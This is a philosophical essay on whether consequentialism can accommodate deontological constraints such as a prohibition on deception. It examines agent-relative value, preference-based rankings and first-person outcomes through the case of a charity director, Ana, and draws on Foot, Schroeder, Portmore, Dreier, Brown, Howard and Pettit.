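The Compelling Idea, as philosophers call it, is that it can "never be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a ...", in Foot's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Scheffler's version, people may always act to bring about the best outcome, judged impersonally. In the minimising variant, one deception is better than two, so on this idea Ana may deceive her donor. Anyone who accepts a constraint against deception has to reject the idea or show that it means something else.

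Foot felt the appeal of this idea but wanted to dispel it. She thought we understand "the best outcome" only as the outcome a benevolent person would favour among those that justice permits us to bring about. If she was right, Ana must know whether justice permits the fraud before she can ask which outcome is best, so the idea provides no argument for committing the fraud.

On a more modest version, people may always choose the option that is best in terms of whatever matters morally. Hardly anyone would deny this. Nozick could accept it as readily as Bentham, so it can't be what distinguishes consequentialism from other theories.

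Hurley (2018), in *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction*, questions whether Scheffler's version is compelling. Nearly everyone agrees that people sometimes have decisive reasons not to produce the impersonally best outcome. A parent, for instance, may have decisive reasons to look after her own child even when she could do more good elsewhere. We accept this as common sense, without a precise account of when such reasons are decisive. Common sense also holds that people sometimes have decisive moral reasons not to lie or break a promise for the sake of the best outcome, and Hurley sees no reason to demand more evidence in the moral case. A traditional utilitarian could answer that morality, unlike practical reason in general, has to be impartial. But a constraint that applies equally to everyone is impartial in one sense, so the utilitarian would have to explain why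 morality must be impartial in a stronger sense.

### "Best" and "best relative to Ana"

Many consequentializers hope to keep both the constraint and the Compelling Idea by replacing "best" with "best relative to the agent". Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, examines an early version of Portmore's view on which "good" works like "I" or "here", so its meaning depends on the speaker. With the weights used earlier, Ana can truly say that deceiving a donor herself would be worse than both of the other directors doing so. A bystander scores the outcome at −1 if she deceives and −2 if she refuses. He must therefore say that deceiving would have the best outcome and that Ana may not do it, which contradicts the Compelling Idea.

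Even if each person could still truly say "I may always do what is best", it doesn't follow that everyone may always do what is best. Similarly, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it doesn't follow that everyone is here now.

Perhaps "best" means best relative to the agent the sentence is about, rather than to the speaker. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, replies that the Compelling Idea would then be ambiguous, since "best" could also be relative to some other person, and competent speakers notice no such ambiguity. They also take the Compelling Idea to imply that there is a single ordering of outcomes and that everyone may always bring about the highest-ranked outcome available to them, which an agent-relative theory denies.

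Schroeder's deeper objection is that we may not understand "good relative to Ana". It doesn't mean "good for Ana", because keeping a promise can leave her worse off. If it means "good from Ana's point of view", and her point of view consists of her beliefs, then the constraint depends on a mistake, since her deception is not really worse than two similar ones. The remaining possibility is that the phrase is a technical term that gets its meaning entirely from the theory, as "electron" does from physics. In that case we could replace "good" with any other word. A theory on which each person should produce as much as possible of what is "orange relative to" her would be the same theory, and nobody would find it compelling.

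Schroeder allows that we might have reason to believe in relative goodness because of what it explains, as we do with electrons, but he argues that its appeal can't come from the ordinary word "good". He also complains that agent-relative theories are less simple than they look, because a deontologist needs one list of wrong acts while an agent-relative theorist needs a list for each person. This seems unfair, because Ana's formula becomes Bert's when we replace her name with his, and Schroeder himself expects that consequentializers could explain why the lists are alike.

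### What an agent ought to prefer

Portmore and Dreier can answer that their rankings concern preference and not a special kind of goodness. Their Compelling Idea is that a person may always bring about the outcome she ought to prefer. Egoism and utilitarianism both accept this idea and disagree only about what people ought to prefer, which would explain why both have seemed attractive.

Schroeder found a problem with the most natural way to spell this out. On this account, an outcome is better if everyone ought to prefer it, and better relative to Ana if she ought to prefer it. The minimising variant is puzzling only because one deception is better than two. But then everyone, including Ana, ought to prefer one deception. So one deception is also better relative to her, and the constraint disappears.

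A consequentializer can avoid this problem by defining "better" as what people ought to prefer from a universal point of view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. A parent may then prefer that her own child is rescued rather than a more gifted one, even if the second outcome is better. This is a reasonable account of "better" and "ought to prefer", but it implies that Ana ought to prefer the worse outcome. According to Foot's version of the Compelling Idea, that can never be right. Portmore and Dreier think Foot was mistaken about this, so they can't count the appeal of her version as support for theirs.

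Schroeder adds a problem in a footnote. Suppose Franz could stop two other people from preferring a worse outcome to a better one by preferring the worse outcome himself. It doesn't follow that he ought to prefer it. Preferences therefore seem to obey constraints of their own, and nobody thinks we need a special kind of value to explain them. If these constraints aren't puzzling, constraints on action may not have needed such an explanation either.

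Benjamin Sachs raised a different objection in 2010. Whenever consequentializers find a ranking that matches a deontologist's verdicts, the deontologist can adopt the ranking too. Nozick could say that Ana ought to prefer the outcome in which she cheats nobody, because cheating people violates their rights. He could then agree that she may always bring about the outcome she ought to prefer. The Compelling Idea would then be true without supporting consequentialism over its rivals.

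Sachs conceded that this works only if the idea says nothing about why acts are right. Portmore therefore builds the explanation into it, holding that acts are right because of the agent's reasons for preferring their outcomes. Nozick can't accept that explanation. But adding it makes the idea much more theoretical than Foot's simple thought, and Portmore defends it by claiming that people who act intentionally always aim to make the world go a certain way.

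Hurley doubts that all reasons for action are reasons to bring something about. People have reasons to walk, to argue and to keep promises, and bringing about a result seems to be only one kind of action among these. If someone plants a tree because she promised to, her reason is the promise, which need not serve some further result. Hurley also compares a person's relation to her own acts with her relation to other people's. I can bring it about that Sue goes to a meeting by paying her or calling in a favour. If my own reason to go were likewise a reason to bring it about that I go, I could act on it by having someone hypnotise me into going, which is a strange way to think about a reason for simply going.

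Portmore can reply that "bringing about" need not be causal. Even Pettit, who rejects Portmore's definition of consequentialism, agrees that an act can have the non-causal consequence of breaking a promise. On this reading, a person who goes to the meeting brings it about that she goes, so the hypnosis example is irrelevant. The reply is fair, but it leaves the Compelling Idea with less content to find compelling. If every reason to keep a promise is automatically a reason to bring it about that one keeps it, a deontologist can accept the idea without giving anything up.

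### Whether the same verdicts make the same theory

Dreier used consequentializing to argue more radically that every plausible moral theory has an act-consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts in every possible situation, and that the theory and its counterpart are notational variants. On his view, "Ana would wrong her donor" and "the outcome ranks lower for Ana" describe the same moral fact, just as "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit" describe the same temperature. If Dreier is right, there is no substantive difference between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

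His main reason is that our ordinary notion of a good outcome has too little content to be distinguished from the notion of what we are to choose. An example by Frank Jackson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, suggests that the two notions are distinct. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms. If I raise neither, or only the right, the result will be acceptable. If I raise only the left, it will be dreadful. I am free to raise both, but I know that if I raise my left arm, I won't raise my right.

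Some theorists say I ought not to raise my left arm, because of what would actually follow. Others say I ought to raise it, because doing so is part of the best thing I could do. They disagree even though they rank every outcome the same way. Portmore relied on the second view when he argued that Ana should refuse to file today's false report even if she will file two later. Dreier could insist that the two sides must really rank the outcomes differently, but Nair argues that this would commit one of them to a very implausible ranking.

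Campbell Brown (2011) challenged the claim that every theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Suppose Ana has promised the same grant to two charities. She can pay the first, pay the second or pay neither, and each option breaks at least one promise. Under a theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises, all three options are wrong.

Act-consequentialism can't reproduce this verdict with an ordinary ranking of outcomes. It counts an act as wrong only if some alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. If the ranking of the three options contains no circles, at least one option has nothing ranked above it, and act-consequentialism permits that option.

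Martin Peterson proposed accepting a circular ranking. Paying the first charity could outrank paying the second, which outranks paying neither, which outranks paying the first. Each option is then outranked by another, so all are wrong. Brown denies that an act-consequentialist may use such a ranking. It is also hard to believe in this case because, in either direction, it ranks paying neither charity above paying one of them, although paying neither breaks two promises instead of one.

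Dreier replied that theories on which every option can be wrong are implausible, so a consequentializer needn't match them. Many people would agree about Ana, who presumably ought to pay one charity and apologise to the other. But this reply makes the claim that every *plausible* theory has a consequentialist counterpart depend on prior moral judgements about which theories are plausible.

Permissions are also hard to fit into the simple definition. Suppose I own two painkillers and need both to relieve my pain, while two strangers with equal pain need one each. Most people think I may keep the painkillers or give them away. Portmore has described a theory that permits both by using two rankings. The first counts only the benefit to others, and the second counts everybody's benefit but multiplies mine by ten. If relief is worth 1 to each person, keeping the painkillers scores 0 on the first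 ranking and 10 on the second, while giving them away scores 2 on both. An act is wrong only if some alternative scores higher on both rankings, so neither option is wrong. But a theory with two rankings and a multiplier of ten is quite different from the idea that one may do what is best.

Brown's argument does not trouble Portmore, who wants a better theory than either utilitarianism or deontology and is willing to give up some deontological verdicts. It matters to Dreier, who needs an exact match. It could also matter to Lazar, who wants a ranking only as a tool.

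### Whether the explanation runs backwards

Even if two theories reach exactly the same verdicts, they may explain them differently. Ross holds that broken promises are bad because breaking them is wrong, which reverses Portmore's order of explanation. This view goes back at least to E. F. Carritt in 1928. Emet goes further and argues that constraints are incompatible with any theory that grounds all reasons in value.

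Portmore replied to Christopher Howard by tracing the agent's preference to respect for the victim. This answers the charge that his theory is self-centred, but it also makes the theory sound Kantian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the consequentialist label by distinguishing the feature that makes acts right from the deeper rationale for that feature. A believer might hold that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being perfectly good, wills whatever produces the most happiness. She would agree with utilitarians about every act, and happiness would be the ultimate rationale for her verdicts, but she would not be a utilitarian. If she became convinced that God wanted people to torture children for fun, she would have to say, unlike a utilitarian, that doing so was right.

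We could use the example to test Portmore's claim. Suppose someone convinced Ana that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she deceives her donor, although she would still be treating him as a mere means. A Kantian would say that deceiving him was still wrong, but Portmore would have to say that it was permissible. So the two theories differ, and the charge that Portmore is a Kantian under another name is not quite right.

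It is less clear how much the difference matters. The believer's God always wills what produces the most happiness, so one could reasonably ask why we shouldn't explain rightness by happiness directly. Similarly, Ana's donor deserves respect, which gives her a reason to prefer not to deceive him, which in turn gives her a reason not to deceive him. The middle step adds something only if preferences explain something that respect alone can't. Portmore could point to the case where n = 1,000,000, in which respect for the officials and concern for the additional lives combine in one preference, and concern for the lives outweighs respect. But Ross could weigh the same two considerations without mentioning preferences. The objection that the explanation runs backwards therefore doesn't refute Portmore, but he still has to explain what going through outcomes achieves.

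### One ranking for everyone

Consequentializers could avoid most of these disputes if a single ranking, shared by everyone, could support constraints. Schroeder gives the usual argument that it can't, which works for deceptions as well as for the murders he discusses. Call the other two directors Bert and Carl. Ana may not deceive anyone to stop both of them, so a shared ranking must put "Bert and Carl deceive" above "Ana deceives". By the same reasoning about Bert, it must put "Ana and Carl deceive" above "Bert deceives". More deceptions are also worse than fewer. Together these claims give:

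Bert and Carl > Ana > Ana and Carl > Bert > Bert and Carl

The outcome in which Bert and Carl deceive would have to rank above itself, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that Ana's deception has the same value whatever its purpose. The shared ranking described earlier drops this assumption, since it heavily penalizes deceptions committed to prevent other deceptions. When Ana has the chance to stop the other two, only her deception would be preventive, and when Bert has the chance, only his would be. The heavy penalty depends on the act's purpose and not on who performs it, so no contradiction arises. But under rankings of this kind, which Dougherty and Setiya have discussed, a preventive deception is still the better option when it would stop enough other preventive ones. Pettit resists the whole project and sees nothing counter-intuitive in a consequentialist who promotes respect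 for people overall, even though deontologists would call respect a constraint on each agent's own conduct.

Nathan Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, keeps value neutral by changing what has value. He starts from theories that judge an act by the outcomes the agent can expect. For example, Lois Lane can make one phone call to save the world, but she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She thinks a rescue by Superman is worth 10 and a rescue by Clark is worth 1. She also thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the one she calls will come, and a 1 per cent chance that the other will come instead. By her estimates, calling Superman is worth 9.91 and calling Clark is worth 1.09, although the same man would come either way. Her two expected outcomes differ in value only because of how she thinks of him.

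Howard then applies this to thoughts about oneself. "I deceive my donor" and "Ana deceives her donor" describe the same event, but only Ana can think of it in the first way. Suppose everyone ranks "I deceive someone" below an outcome in which two other people deceive. Then Ana ought to refuse, and so ought Bert when he faces the same choice. There is no contradiction, because Ana's first-person outcome is never among Bert's options. Howard compares them to two people at lunch who may agree completely about what is good to eat but order differently because one has a menu of soups and the other a menu of sandwiches.

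Howard admits that his theory is formally equivalent to an agent-relative ranking, since one can vary either the standard or what it applies to. He thinks the difference still matters because his version uses "good" in its familiar sense. His version also answers Brown's argument that such theories give each person a separate thing to maximise, because everyone maximises the same value, only over different sets of outcomes.

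One objection is that a single event can't have two values. Howard replies that the outcomes in question are representations, like two paintings of the same landscape, one of which may be beautiful and the other ugly. He also argues that deontologists are in no better position, because their rule "It is wrong to deceive" tacitly means "It is wrong that you yourself deceive". If Ana forgot who she was, she could accept "It is wrong that Ana deceives" and still see no objection to filing the false report herself. So any theory with constraints has to give special importance to the first person.

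This last argument is persuasive, but it supports constraints of all kinds, not specifically a theory of value. The example of Lois Lane is less helpful than it looks, because she distinguishes the two rescues only out of ignorance. Once she learned that Clark was Superman, she would value them equally. Ana already knows who she is, and the first-person outcome is still supposed to be worse. The Lois Lane example shows that ways of thinking can affect expected value when someone is ignorant, but not that they do so when there is nothing left to learn.

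Howard concedes two oddities. Governments can't add up these first-person values, because nobody can think another person's first-person thoughts. And everyone has a reason to regard Ana's first-person outcome as bad, although only she can think of it that way or act on the reason. This neutral value does little of what neutral values normally do, since only one person can ever act on it. Pettit's definition would probably exclude it, since he rules out goods that one can describe only with words like "my". Ana's later deceptions would also be a problem, because they are as much hers as today's. Howard suggests in a note that times may need the same treatment as persons, so that the worst outcome would be "I deceive someone now".

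In his own paper, Pettit enlarges the set of neutral goods without trying to produce constraints. He argues that an act's consequences include what it gives people because of the attitude behind it. If I help a new colleague move house because I want a favour, she gets only the help. If I do it as a friend, she can also rely on my help, because I would have given it even if it had been inconvenient. Honesty and respect are goods of this kind too. An honest director gives people true reports and would go on doing so even when a lie would serve her better.

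On this view, Ana's fraud deprives the officials of more than a single true report, which gives a direct consequentialist a stronger reason to refuse at n = 11, but that reason is neutral. In the minimising variant, Ana's donor would lose her honesty if she deceived, and the other two donors would lose their own directors' honesty if she did not. Two such losses are worse than one, so Pettit's account still favours the deception if nothing else distinguishes the cases.

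### The word and the explanation

In a note to his 2006 article, Schroeder describes the argument over whether agent-relative theories count as consequentialist as "verbal, but heated". He reports a suggestion by Shelly Kagan and John Broome to call the broader class "teleological". Portmore's theory would then be teleological, and "consequentialist" would be reserved for theories that give everyone the same aims. Pettit's usage has the practical advantage that a substantial range of views count as non-consequentialist, whereas almost none do on the most permissive test. But it groups Portmore with Nozick, even though they disagree about why acts are wrong. The choice between these usages doesn't change any verdict about Ana.

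The dispute about explanation is substantive, because the theories disagree about what would have to change for the fraud to become permissible. Suppose that, in the case at n = 11, teaching directors a rule against fraud did more harm than good, even counting the effects on trust. Hooker's ideal code would no longer contain the rule, so the fraud would not be wrong for breaking it. Nozick's verdict would not change, because the money would still belong to the other charity. Portmore's probably would not change either, because Ana would show the officials as little respect as before. Railton's criterion already favoured the fraud at n = 11.

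Suppose instead that the rule does as much good as ever, but the officials have freely agreed in advance to let other charities use false reports to take their money whenever this would save more people. Nozick would lose his objection, and Portmore would lose much of his. Hooker would have to ask whether a code with an exception for such agreements would do more good than one without it.

Hooker's prohibition thus depends on how people fare when they accept it, although he does not judge acts by their outcomes. Portmore does, but his prohibition depends mainly on something that is part of the outcome as soon as Ana files the report, whatever happens to anyone afterwards.
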